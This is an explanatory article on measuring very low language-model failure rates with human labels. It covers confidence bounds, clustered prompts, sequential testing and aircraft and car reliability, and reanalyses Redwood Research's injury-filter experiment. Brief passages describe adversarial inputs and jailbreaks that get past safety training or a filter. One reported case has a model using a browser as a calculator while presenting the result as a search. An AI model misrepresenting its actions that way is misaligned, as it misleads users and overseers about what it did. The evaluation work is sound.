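# Measuring very low failure rates in language models when humans must judge the outputs

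## The failure rate and why people have to judge it

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text in response to text. Most of its outputs are acceptable, but a few are failures, such as replies that give dangerous medical advice or help with a crime. The failure rate is the probability that an output is a particular kind of failure, and developers try to estimate it before they release a model. For serious failures, it may be one in ten thousand or much lower. Rates that low are hard to measure, especially when no program can recognise the failure and a person has to read the outputs and judge them.

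### What the rate averages over

Chance enters twice. Users send different inputs, and the model can answer the same input differently each time, because it picks every next word partly at random. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation from the choice of questions "data noise" and the variation among answers to one question "prediction noise". The failure rate averages over both. Write D(x) for the probability that input x turns up, and q(x) for the probability that the model's output on x is a failure. Then

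p = Σ D(x) · q(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, define the failure rate in this way, as an expectation (a probability-weighted average) over inputs of the chance that the model fails on each.

Suppose an input x is a question about whether someone can take two painkillers together, and the model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, so q(x) = 0.0001. Someone who asks the question a hundred times has a 99% chance of seeing only good answers, and would be wrong to call the input safe.

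Now imagine two models. One, call it Even, has this same small chance of failing on every input. The other, Patchy, answers 9,999 of every 10,000 inputs perfectly and fails every single time on the one that remains. Both have p = 0.0001. Real models seem to mix the two patterns. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found queries on which harmful outputs appeared only after 10,000 samples or more, much as they would with Even. Kim and colleagues found something closer to Patchy in school arithmetic: about 82% of one small model's failures on a problem about juggling balls came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. (They scored a majority vote over repeated answers, which filters out sporadic errors, so single answers would probably look less patchy.)

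The definition also includes the model's settings, such as temperature, which controls how much chance there is in the choice of each word. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier results, and gives an example of a true/false test on which the average score moves from 2/3 to 3/4 when the temperature drops to zero. The chosen distribution, on which p is defined, therefore means a fixed source of inputs together with the settings the model uses to answer them.

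### Small rates, many uses

The expected number of failures is p times the number of uses. At p = 0.0001, a service that produces ten million outputs a day produces about 1,000 failures a day. By mid-2025, ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that volume, the same p would mean 250,000 failures a day. Use has grown since then, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported the company's newer figure.

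Ordinary tests are far too small to measure such rates. Kim and colleagues compare a model that is right 99.9% of the time with one that is right 99.999% of the time. Over a million queries, the first would fail about 1,000 times and the second about 10 times. On a test of 300 questions, either model would most likely make no mistakes. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries.

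Multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries gives the average number of failures, not the chance of seeing at least one. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That averages one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Their footnote treats the two numbers as equal, which is approximately right only when the expected number of failures is well below one.

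How low p has to be depends on how much harm a failure does. A thousand clumsy replies a day may be tolerable. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) consider software agents that might delete a company's database. They count even one-in-a-billion failures as a practical concern when a billion people are running agents.

### Which failures need a person

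A program can recognise some failures without human help. Kim and colleagues build their problems from templates with blanks for names and numbers. In one, the model is given the length of a fish and the number and length of the remoras attached to it, and must calculate the remoras' combined length as a percentage of the fish's. The numbers determine the right answer, so a program can compare it with the model's. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, study replies that run on too long or repeat themselves, which a program can detect by counting.

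A story continuation in which somebody gets hurt sounds almost as simple to judge. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, set out to filter such continuations from a model's output. *Redwood Research’s current project*, a progress note on the work, describes how hard it was to define an injury. The official rules excluded damage to skeletons and robots, which left the labellers asking about vampires, who are undead but quite human, and the Terminator, who is a cyborg. In some stories, a character's sentience is a plot twist. The judgment also depends on the text before the continuation. After a sentence in which the narrator aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger, one continuation ran: "It had the effect that you'd expect." Almost any reader would infer that the man was hurt, though the continuation contains no word for an injury.

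Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) report the later results of that project in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They chose the injury task partly because non-experts could recognise the failures fairly easily. Many other failures are harder to recognise. A doctor has to judge whether a dose is wrong for a patient with kidney disease, and a doctor's hour costs more than an ordinary labeller's. Researchers sometimes use a proxy that a program can easily detect instead. To study how often models give useful instructions for making dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues used proxies including the presence of a single informative keyword. A chemist would still have to judge whether the instructions around the keyword would work.

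Another language model can also judge outputs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used one of the company's own models to grade every output, and they caution that their graders may be imperfect. A model judge gives the rate at which it classifies outputs as failures. Checking how close that rate is to the one people would report requires human labels, each of which is one person's verdict on one output.

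### Three costs

Testing a model this way means drawing inputs, running the model on them and obtaining labels, and the prices differ enormously.

OpenAI can take realistic inputs from its own logs, and Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. Outsiders don't have these logs. When the same researchers replaced recent traffic with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their estimates missed the production rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using the company's own data. Running the model also takes computing time. It takes more when the model writes out long reasoning before it answers, and more still for agents, which may call other programs hundreds of times in one task.

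Labeling is the expensive part of the measurement. At one minute each, a million labels take about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work for one person. Ziegler and colleagues thought it feasible to pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs closely, but not hundreds of millions. Much of the literature on rare failures counts savings in model runs and assumes that judging an output costs almost nothing. But a method that cuts the number of runs a hundredfold may not reduce the number of labels.

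### Estimating a rate from a sample

Suppose a pool of a million outputs contains 100 failures, so p = 0.0001. Nobody knows which outputs are failures, and there is money to label 10,000 outputs. Random sampling means picking the 10,000 so that every output in the pool has the same chance of selection. The share of failures among them is the estimate of p.

If a model fails on one in 10,000 outputs, a random sample of 10,000 contains one failure on average. About 37% of such samples contain no failures, 37% contain one, and the rest contain two or more, so the estimated rate is 0, 0.0001, or at least 0.0002. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples equals the true rate. Labelling the 10,000 most alarming outputs and reporting the share of failures among them would give a biased estimate, almost certainly far too high.

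An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true rate. Its variance is the average squared distance between the estimate and its own mean. For n independent random picks, the variance is p(1 − p)/n, and its square root, the standard error, is a typical size for the estimate's error. In the example, the standard error is 0.0001, as large as the rate itself.

A confidence interval expresses the scatter as a range. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the test, captures the true rate 95% of the time. The usual formula, which Miller recommends for evaluations with many questions, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on an approximation that is unreliable when the sample contains few failures, however many outputs there are. With one failure in 10,000, the interval starts below zero, which is impossible for a rate. With no failures, the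 interval is zero plus or minus zero, which wrongly implies that the test proved the model never fails. For very low rates, an upper bound is more useful. This is the largest failure rate still compatible with the test result at a stated confidence.

All of this assumes that the picks are independent. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Repeated answers to one input raise the same problem for Patchy but not for Even. In Wang's terms, total variance is data variance plus prediction variance. Even has only prediction variance, so 100 answers to each of 100 inputs give as precise an estimate as 10,000 answers to different inputs. Patchy has only data variance. The 100 inputs have about a 1% chance of including a bad one, and the other 99 answers to each input add no information. Since a tester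 cannot know beforehand which kind of model is being tested, the safe way to use a fixed number of labels is to label one answer per new input.

### A new distribution needs a new test

Eshra and colleagues describe a failure probability as a property of the model together with the distribution of prompts. Figures from Williams and colleagues show how much that probability depends on the prompt distribution. They compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in ordinary ChatGPT use with the same model on "challenging prompts", real user prompts that had led to misbehaviour before, and used models to judge the outputs.

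| Kind of failure | Per 100,000 replies in ordinary use | On challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6.7% |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 21.0% |
| Violence | 13.7 | 16.9% |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.0% |

Harassment was about 330 times as frequent on the challenging prompts as in ordinary use. No fixed factor could convert one set of rates to the other, because even the order of the categories changes. Sexual content was eight times as common as violence in ordinary use but less than half as common on the challenging prompts. Extremism was rare in ordinary use and did not appear on the challenging prompts.

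A distribution can also change while keeping the same name. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates varied within a single model's deployment, often by more than they changed between one model and the next, although updates to the model's standing instructions complicate that comparison. Their worst forecast was for how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, later measured 35.2, and attributed most of the error to differences between the test and live environments. Angell and colleagues report that even harmless rewordings of a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

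An attacker can choose the input. Patchy and Even have the same tiny average failure rate, but an attacker who has found Patchy's one bad input gets a failure every time. Choosing inputs doesn't help against Even, so the attacker can only keep asking, with about a 63% chance of at least one failure in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues therefore need a second quantity, the worst-query risk, which is the largest q(x) among the inputs in a deployment. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, likewise warn that very rare inputs can become common once people use jailbreaks, inputs written to get around a model's safety training.

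Conversely, finding an input that triggers a failure does not establish how often the failure happens, as Yang and colleagues note. People who test for the worst case often measure something other than a probability. Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, measured how many minutes a person needed to find an input that got past their filter.

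## How many labels a low failure rate requires

### A test without failures

The cheapest evidence that a failure rate is low is a large random sample in which people find no failures. If a model fails with probability p, each output is acceptable with probability 1 − p, and n independent outputs are all acceptable with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound after such a clean test is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

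(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Solving for n gives the number of labels a developer needs to show that the rate is below a chosen limit.

| Limit on the failure rate | Labels, all of them acceptable | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
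| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 50,000 hours |

Five hundred hours is about three months of full-time work for one person, and 50,000 hours is about 24 years. The number of labels needed to establish a given p does not depend on how many people will use the model, although a service with ten million outputs a day probably needs a lower p than a small one.

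The 95% confidence means that if the true rate is 0.0001 or higher, at most 5% of tests with 29,956 labels will find no failures, provided that labellers recognise every failure they see. For 99% confidence, the developer needs 46,050 labels. A smaller test gives a looser bound. In the pool with 100 failures among a million outputs, a sample of 10,000 with no failures gives a 95% upper bound of 0.0003, three times the true rate.

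### Good models that fail the test

A test that allows no failures needs relatively few labels, but many good models do not pass it. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 0.00001, one-tenth of the 0.0001 limit. The chance that 29,956 outputs contain no failures is (1 − 0.00001)^29,956, or 74%. The other 26% of the time, the developer finds at least one failure and cannot claim that the model meets the limit, even though it does.

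Allowing a few failures makes the test fairer. After k failures, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. When failures are rare, their number closely follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = np, so the bound comes from solving

e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2 + … + λ^k/k!) = 0.05

and dividing λ by n. The bound is about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. One failure in 30,000 labels therefore gives a bound of about 0.00016. To keep the bound at 0.0001, the developer has to plan a larger test from the start.

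| Failures allowed | Labels for a limit of 0.0001 | Chance of rejecting a model ten times better than the limit | Chance of rejecting a model twice as good as the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 26% | 78% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 8% | 69% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 3% | 61% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 1% | 54% |

If a model's failure rate is one tenth of the limit, about 17,000 extra labels cut the risk of wrongly rejecting it by two thirds. A model with a failure rate of half the limit will probably be rejected even with 77,500 labels. Developers who expect a failure rate close to the limit need much larger tests.

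### Intervals when failures are few

The usual normal interval has zero width when a test finds no failures, because it estimates the standard error from the sample. With 10,000 random labels from the pool above, the interval misses the true rate when the sample contains no failures or, very rarely, six or more. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

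Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, studied the same weakness in small language-model evaluations. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal interval for large samples. They simulated 20,000 evaluations at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. At 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals captured the true rate 92.5% of the time. On a real test with 20 questions about using software tools, some normal intervals had no width and others extended below 0% or above 100%. In their title, they advise against the method for "fewer than a few hundred datapoints". When failures are rare, though, the number of failures matters more than the number of labels. Normal intervals from 10,000 labels with one expected failure capture the true rate less often than those from their 100 questions did.

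Several other methods avoid the collapse. Clopper and Pearson's exact interval, from 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly, and the zero-failure bound is a special case of its one-sided form. Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but calculates a separate standard error for each candidate value of p. It includes every candidate that is within a set number of its own standard errors of the observed share. Since the standard error is above zero for every candidate between 0 and 1, the interval always has some width.

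A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p before the test. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the results to give a new distribution, the posterior. With a uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the posterior after k failures in n labels is a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. The upper bound is the value below which 95% of the posterior lies. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1.

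| Method | 0 failures | 1 failure | 2 failures | 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 2.6/n | 4.3/n | 5.8/n |
| Wilson | 2.7/n | 4.5/n | 6.0/n | 7.5/n |
| Exact | 3.0/n | 4.7/n | 6.3/n | 7.8/n |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 3.0/n | 4.7/n | 6.3/n | 7.8/n |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 1.9/n | 3.9/n | 5.5/n | 7.0/n |

All the entries are one-sided 95% upper bounds for small p. The uniform prior and the exact method give almost identical bounds, but only the Bayesian bound can be read as having a 95% probability of lying above p, given the prior. The 95% for the exact method means that, over repeated samples, the bound would fall below the true p at most 5% of the time.

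Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider the exact interval too wide. Their advice is sensible for reporting accuracy on an ordinary benchmark, but the exact bound seems better for setting an upper limit on a rare failure rate. If n labeled outputs contain no failures, the Wilson bound is 2.7/n. A model with exactly that failure rate would produce no failures in n outputs 6.7% of the time, more than the intended 5%. For a model at the Jeffreys bound, this would happen 14.7% of the time. The paper's simulations could hardly have revealed the problem, because they spread success rates evenly between 0 and 1, and such rates almost never come within 0.0001 of either end. The exact method requires some extra labels, but a bound that is too low could lead evaluators to approve a dangerous model.

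### Bounding, estimating and comparing

A bound may be all that a release decision requires. Estimating the rate itself is much more expensive, because the developer has to find failures and count them. The standard error of the estimate is about √(p/n), and dividing it by p gives the relative error:

1/√(np).

The relative precision depends only on np, the expected number of failures in the sample. For an error of ±20% at 95% confidence, 1.96/√(np) must equal 0.2, which gives 96 failures. Liu's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* also gives a rough figure of 100 for YouTube, where human raters judge whether videos break the site's rules. Uniform samples of YouTube videos usually contained no violations of the rarer kinds.

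At p = 0.0001, finding 100 failures takes about a million labels, 33 times as many as the clean test. Estimating the rate to within ±50% would take about 154,000 labels, and to within ±10% about 3.8 million. Kim and colleagues do the same calculation for a rate of 0.00001 and get ten million model runs for a standard error one tenth the size of the rate.

Labelling the whole pool of a million outputs would still leave p uncertain by about 20%. People would find all 100 failures in that pool, but another million outputs from the same distribution might easily contain 85 or 115.

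Comparing two models can cost more still. Miller gives a sample-size formula for comparisons and works through an ordinary benchmark on which about 970 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference in accuracy. If the two models answer separate random inputs and have low failure rates p₁ and p₂, the same reasoning gives

labels per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between two equally good models to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. People have to label about 471,000 outputs from each model to distinguish a failure rate of 0.0001 from one of 0.00005. If the second model's failure rate is only 20% lower than the first's, they have to label about 3.5 million from each.

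Miller recommends giving both models the same questions, so that the difficulty of individual questions cancels out. When failures are rare, how much this reduces the number of labels depends on whether the models fail on the same inputs. It doesn't help with two models like Even, which have the same small chance of failure on every input, but it can help a lot with two models like Patchy. Suppose a new version fixes half of the old version's bad inputs and introduces no new ones. Then only the fixed inputs distinguish the versions, and about 157,000 shared inputs are enough. Labeling both versions' outputs takes 314,000 labels, a third of the 942,000 needed with separate inputs.

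### Related prompts

All these numbers refer to independent labels. In practice, prompts often come in families, such as messages from one conversation, questions about one news event or variants of one template. If a model tends to fail on whole families, ten labels from one family are worth less than ten labels from ten families. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

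where m is the number of labels per family. The intraclass correlation ρ is 0 when outputs in the same family are no more alike than any others, and 1 when a family's outputs are either all failures or all acceptable. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

With 30,000 clean labels, 100 from each of 300 templates, the upper bound is 0.0001 if ρ is 0 and 0.01 if ρ is 1, because the test then amounts to 300 independent observations. Real data lie in between. The reading test on which Miller found a threefold increase in the standard error had 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Tripling the standard error divides the effective sample size by about nine, leaving the equivalent of roughly 1,000 independent questions.

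*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how well the design effect predicts the noise in language-model evaluations. On school arithmetic problems built from templates, ρ was about 0.74. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score about half the time. Programming tasks from the same software project were much less alike, with a ρ of about 0.037, but 40 tasks from two projects were still only as informative as about 26 chosen at random.

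A test in which every output is acceptable provides no information about ρ, because the results don't vary within or between families. The clustered standard error, which is meant to correct for related questions, is also zero. ρ therefore has to be estimated from other data, such as an earlier model's failures. Qiu tried this on the arithmetic problems by widening the ordinary intervals with a ρ estimated from separate questions, and coverage rose to between 93% and 98%. The correction worked less well for a rarer failure, in which the model got a problem wrong on all sixteen attempts. For this failure, the widened intervals contained the true rate only 76% of the time with ten templates.

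*evalci* (2026), a Python library for evaluations, computes clustered and paired intervals. But no software can estimate ρ from labels that are all the same, so a developer who wants a very low bound should take one prompt per family wherever possible.

### Stopping when the result looks good

The 5% error rate of the clean test assumes that the developer chose the number of labels in advance. Suppose the developer plans 29,956 labels, finds one failure, and continues to 47,400, the size for a test that allows one failure. A model with a failure rate of exactly 0.0001 then has a 7.6% chance of passing at one of the two sizes. Extending the test again to 63,000 and then to 77,500 labels raises the chance to about 11%. With unlimited extensions, the model would be certain to pass eventually.

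Repairing the model and testing it again has a similar effect. If ten successive versions all have a failure rate of 0.0001, and each is given a new test with 29,956 labels, there is a 40% chance that at least one version passes.

A sequential test lets a developer check the results after every label and stop early. One form goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. It compares two possible rates, such as 0.0001 and 0.00001, by tracking how much more probable the results are under the lower rate than under the higher one. This ratio starts at 1. Each acceptable output multiplies it by 0.99999/0.9999, or about 1.00009, and each failure divides it by 10. If the true rate is 0.0001 or higher, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the developer looks. The developer can stop when the ratio reaches 20 and conclude that the rate is below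 0.0001.

Without failures, this takes about 33,300 labels, 11% more than the fixed test. Each failure adds about 25,600. A model with a true failure rate of 0.00001 is certain to pass eventually, after about 44,700 labels on average. The extra labels are worthwhile for a developer who is confident that the model's failure rate is well below the limit.

### The same problem in aircraft and cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. A common target for critical flight systems is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that statistical testing could not establish failure rates this low.

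They also rejected two ways around the problem. The first is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the faults that engineers have found and repaired so far, but these models still require too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program. Three versions that each fail once in a thousand runs would all fail together only once in a billion runs if they failed independently, but separate teams can make the same mistakes. To check for independence, engineers would have to observe joint failures, which are as rare as the failures they set out to measure.

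*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed that after a long period without failures, someone with no other evidence should expect only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, the chance that the next m outputs are all acceptable after n acceptable ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 30,000 acceptable outputs, the chance that the next 30,000 are all acceptable is about one half. For a service producing ten million outputs a day, the chance that a whole day's outputs are acceptable is 0.3%. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* called the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

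Self-driving cars are a more familiar case. In the RAND Corporation study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars match that record would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

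Showing that self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes about five billion miles of driving. At that distance, a fleet that really was 20% safer would have only about an even chance of passing the test, and an 80% chance would take about 11 billion miles. The five-billion figure relies on the normal distribution, which is a reasonably good approximation here because a fleet that safe would have about 43 fatal events over that distance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects to the figure because the approximation is inaccurate when crashes are few.

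A limit of one failure in 10,000 outputs is much less strict than the limit carmakers have to test. If a language model had a comparable limit of one failure in 100 million outputs, testing it would take 300 million labels, even if no failures were found.

### Prior knowledge in place of labels

A developer usually has evidence besides testing, such as how the model was built and how similar models performed, and a Bayesian prior can take that evidence into account. But the choice of prior has a large effect when the test contains no failures. The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both meant to express ignorance, yet switching from uniform to Jeffreys cuts the number of labels needed for a limit of 0.0001 on the failure rate from 29,956 to about 19,200.

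Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to avoid choosing a complete prior. The assessor makes only a limited statement, such as being 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the least confidence in the final claim. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ in the target and wants to show that the rate is below a looser limit p. After a clean test, the worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p. The confidence that the rate is below p is then

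θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives approximately

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

For cars, Zhao and colleagues set the limit p to the human fatality rate and the target ε to a hundredth of it. With 90% prior confidence that the car meets the target, 69 million miles without a death are enough, a quarter of the RAND figure. With 10% prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. The same formula applies to a language model with a limit of 0.0001 and a target of 0.000001.

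| Prior confidence that the rate is at most one in a million | Clean labels needed to show it is below one in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,900 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 80% | 15,700 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

With 50% prior confidence, the developer needs almost as many labels as the rule of three requires. The test becomes short only if the developer can already justify about 90% confidence that the model is a hundred times better than the limit. At 95%, the prior alone establishes the claim. No number of clean labels can support a bound below ε, because the worst-case prior gives no probability to rates below ε.

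A single failure can cancel the reduction in testing that prior confidence allows. Zhao and colleagues calculate that supporting a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death requires 3.88 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. The assessor's statement allows for the possibility that the good cars are almost perfect. Such cars would be extremely unlikely to cause a death, so a death is strong evidence that the cars are unsafe.

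The 90% figure needs evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the fraction of similar systems that proved safe after long use, counting only those that had passed similar checks. For the language model in the table, this would require nine out of ten comparable models to have failure rates below one in a million. Confirming such a rate for even one model by random labelling would take about three million labels with no failures. Cars can also have simple safety systems, such as one that stops the car, and engineers can verify these without relying on machine learning. There is seldom such a simple safeguard against a language model's failures of judgment.

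*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) doubts that evidence from earlier versions of a model can support a reliability claim for machine-learning software, because the models are so hard to explain. Calculations by Zhao and colleagues show that the value of such evidence depends heavily on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death. At 99% confidence, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. OpenAI's forecasts, one of which was too low by a factor of 20, suggest that such confidence is hard to justify for language models.

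Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the conservative method to tests whose results may depend on one another. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a form of staged deployment in which a small fleet's safe record gradually justifies a larger fleet. Language-model developers can also release a model in stages, but they learn less from an early period without reported failures, because a user who receives dangerous medical advice may never realise it, whereas a fatal crash is hard to overlook. Although deployment supplies millions of outputs at no extra cost, people still have to label them.

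## An experiment with 100,000 human-labelled story snippets

For Redwood Research's injury project, people read 100,033 short pieces of fiction, each at least twice, but the researchers still could not tell which of their four systems failed least often. They had started in 2021 without a fixed reliability target, and *Redwood Research's current project* left open how many "nines" they wanted, where three nines means 99.9%.

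### A filter for a story generator

The system's generator, a language model the team had trained on fan fiction, read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, then estimated the chance that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system threw the sentence away and the generator tried again, up to 100 times. A failure was a sentence that introduced an injury and that the classifier let through.

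Ziegler and colleagues compared four classifiers, each trained on 166,210 labelled snippets (a snippet is a three-sentence prompt plus the next sentence). The first, the baseline, was trained only on story snippets. For the other three, the team replaced some of these with adversarial examples, which are snippets designed so that an earlier classifier would miss an injury. The second classifier's training data included examples that contractors wrote by hand. The third's also included paraphrases of those examples by the language model GPT-3, and the fourth's also included examples that contractors produced with a special editing tool.

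The system used a very strict threshold, rejecting any sentence with a score above about 0.2%. The researchers had people compare pairs of sentences, and lowered the threshold as far as they could before readers would notice a loss of quality. In a final check on 5,000 prompts, readers preferred the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. Each classifier rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but this hardly mattered because a story can continue in many acceptable ways. In the AXRP interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler said he expected that such a strict threshold would be harder to use on a task with fewer good answers.

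### Two misses

For the test set, the team drew new snippets without favouring violent ones. Two people labelled each snippet, and a third settled the 391 cases where the first two disagreed. In the final labels, 2,447 snippets, or 2.4%, were injurious.

| Classifier | Injuries missed | Estimated failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 0.0030% | 0 to 0.0070% |
| With hand-written examples | 3 | 0.0049% | 0 to 0.0100% |
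| With paraphrases added | 2 | 0.0034% | 0 to 0.0080% |
| With tool-assisted examples added | 2 | 0.0022% | 0 to 0.0056% |

The baseline classifier missed two of the 2,447 injurious snippets, a miss rate of 0.08%. The failure rate is the share of injurious snippets among those the classifier accepts, since users see only these. The baseline accepted 74.5% of the 97,586 harmless snippets, or about 72,700, along with the two injurious ones. Its failure rate was therefore about 0.003%, which means the filter had made injuries roughly 800 times rarer. The exact 95% interval runs from about 0.0003% to 0.01%, and its upper end is 30 times its lower end.

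The intervals in the table are narrower because Ziegler and colleagues used the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test set itself and recalculates the estimate each time. With only two misses in the data, about 13% of those samples contain none, so the interval starts at zero, even though the true rate cannot be zero once a failure has occurred. The researchers warned that their intervals were probably too narrow.

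The team had also corrected for the test set's underrepresentation of prompts whose continuations the classifier usually rejects. If the classifier rejects 19 out of 20 continuations of a prompt about a sword fight, and the test set has one continuation per prompt, that prompt has only a 5% chance of appearing among the accepted snippets. In use, the generator keeps trying until a continuation passes, so the prompt almost always leads to an output. Each extra attempt also gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake, as Ziegler explained on AXRP. The team therefore generated 100 more continuations of each prompt, which needed no human labels, and measured what share the classifier accepted. They then weighted each accepted snippet by the inverse of that share, so a snippet from the sword fight prompt counts 20 times.

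These weights account for nearly all of the difference between the baseline's 0.003% and the last classifier's 0.002%, the figures Redwood gave in a blog post summarising the paper. Both classifiers missed two injuries and accepted similar numbers of snippets. An early version of the paper gave a range of 0.002% to 0.005% for all four classifiers, and the final version has the same estimates in an appendix.

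The weights also make the estimates more fragile. They ranged from 1 to 100 and should add up to roughly the number of prompts, about 100,000. A single missed injury with a weight of 100 would have raised the baseline's estimate from 0.003% to about 0.1%. Ziegler and colleagues thought their sample had probably missed a few such failures. The exact interval from 0.0003% to 0.01% does not reflect this risk either.

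The distribution was rather odd because the team had mistakenly trained the generator on the first part of an alphabetical list of stories, most of them about the teenage spy Alex Rider. Ziegler acknowledged on the AXRP podcast that the test might therefore cover only a particular kind of injury.

### Telling 0.002% from 0.003%

Redwood estimated the cost of labelling 30,000 snippets at about $10,000, or 33 cents each. At that price, labelling the test set would cost about $33,000. If the true failure rates were 0.003% for the baseline and 0.002% for the last classifier, the sample-size formula for separate inputs gives about 3.9 million labelled outputs from each system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those labels would cost about $1.3 million per system. With the unrounded estimates of 0.0030% and 0.0022%, each system would need 6.4 million labels.

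The project needed fewer labels because it scored every classifier on the same snippets. Ziegler said on AXRP that labelling each filtered system's outputs separately would have taken four times as many. The labels could be reused because a classifier only scores existing sentences. Two generators would write different sentences, and people would have to read both sets.

Testing the classifiers on the same snippets also removes some of the noise, because comparing two classifiers depends only on the misses they don't share. Only four snippets got past any of the classifiers.

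| Missed sentence | Classifiers that missed it | The researchers' reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Not like Alex", after someone speaks of dying forgotten | All except the last | Clearly injurious, since Alex has died |
| A remark about remembering a past life | All four | Technically injurious |
| A remark that Logan "didn't look so good" last time | Only the last | Probably an injury or illness, but he may have been drunk |
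| A remark that someone will have to stay for a couple of nights | Only the one with hand-written examples | Arguably means that the injuries are worse than expected |

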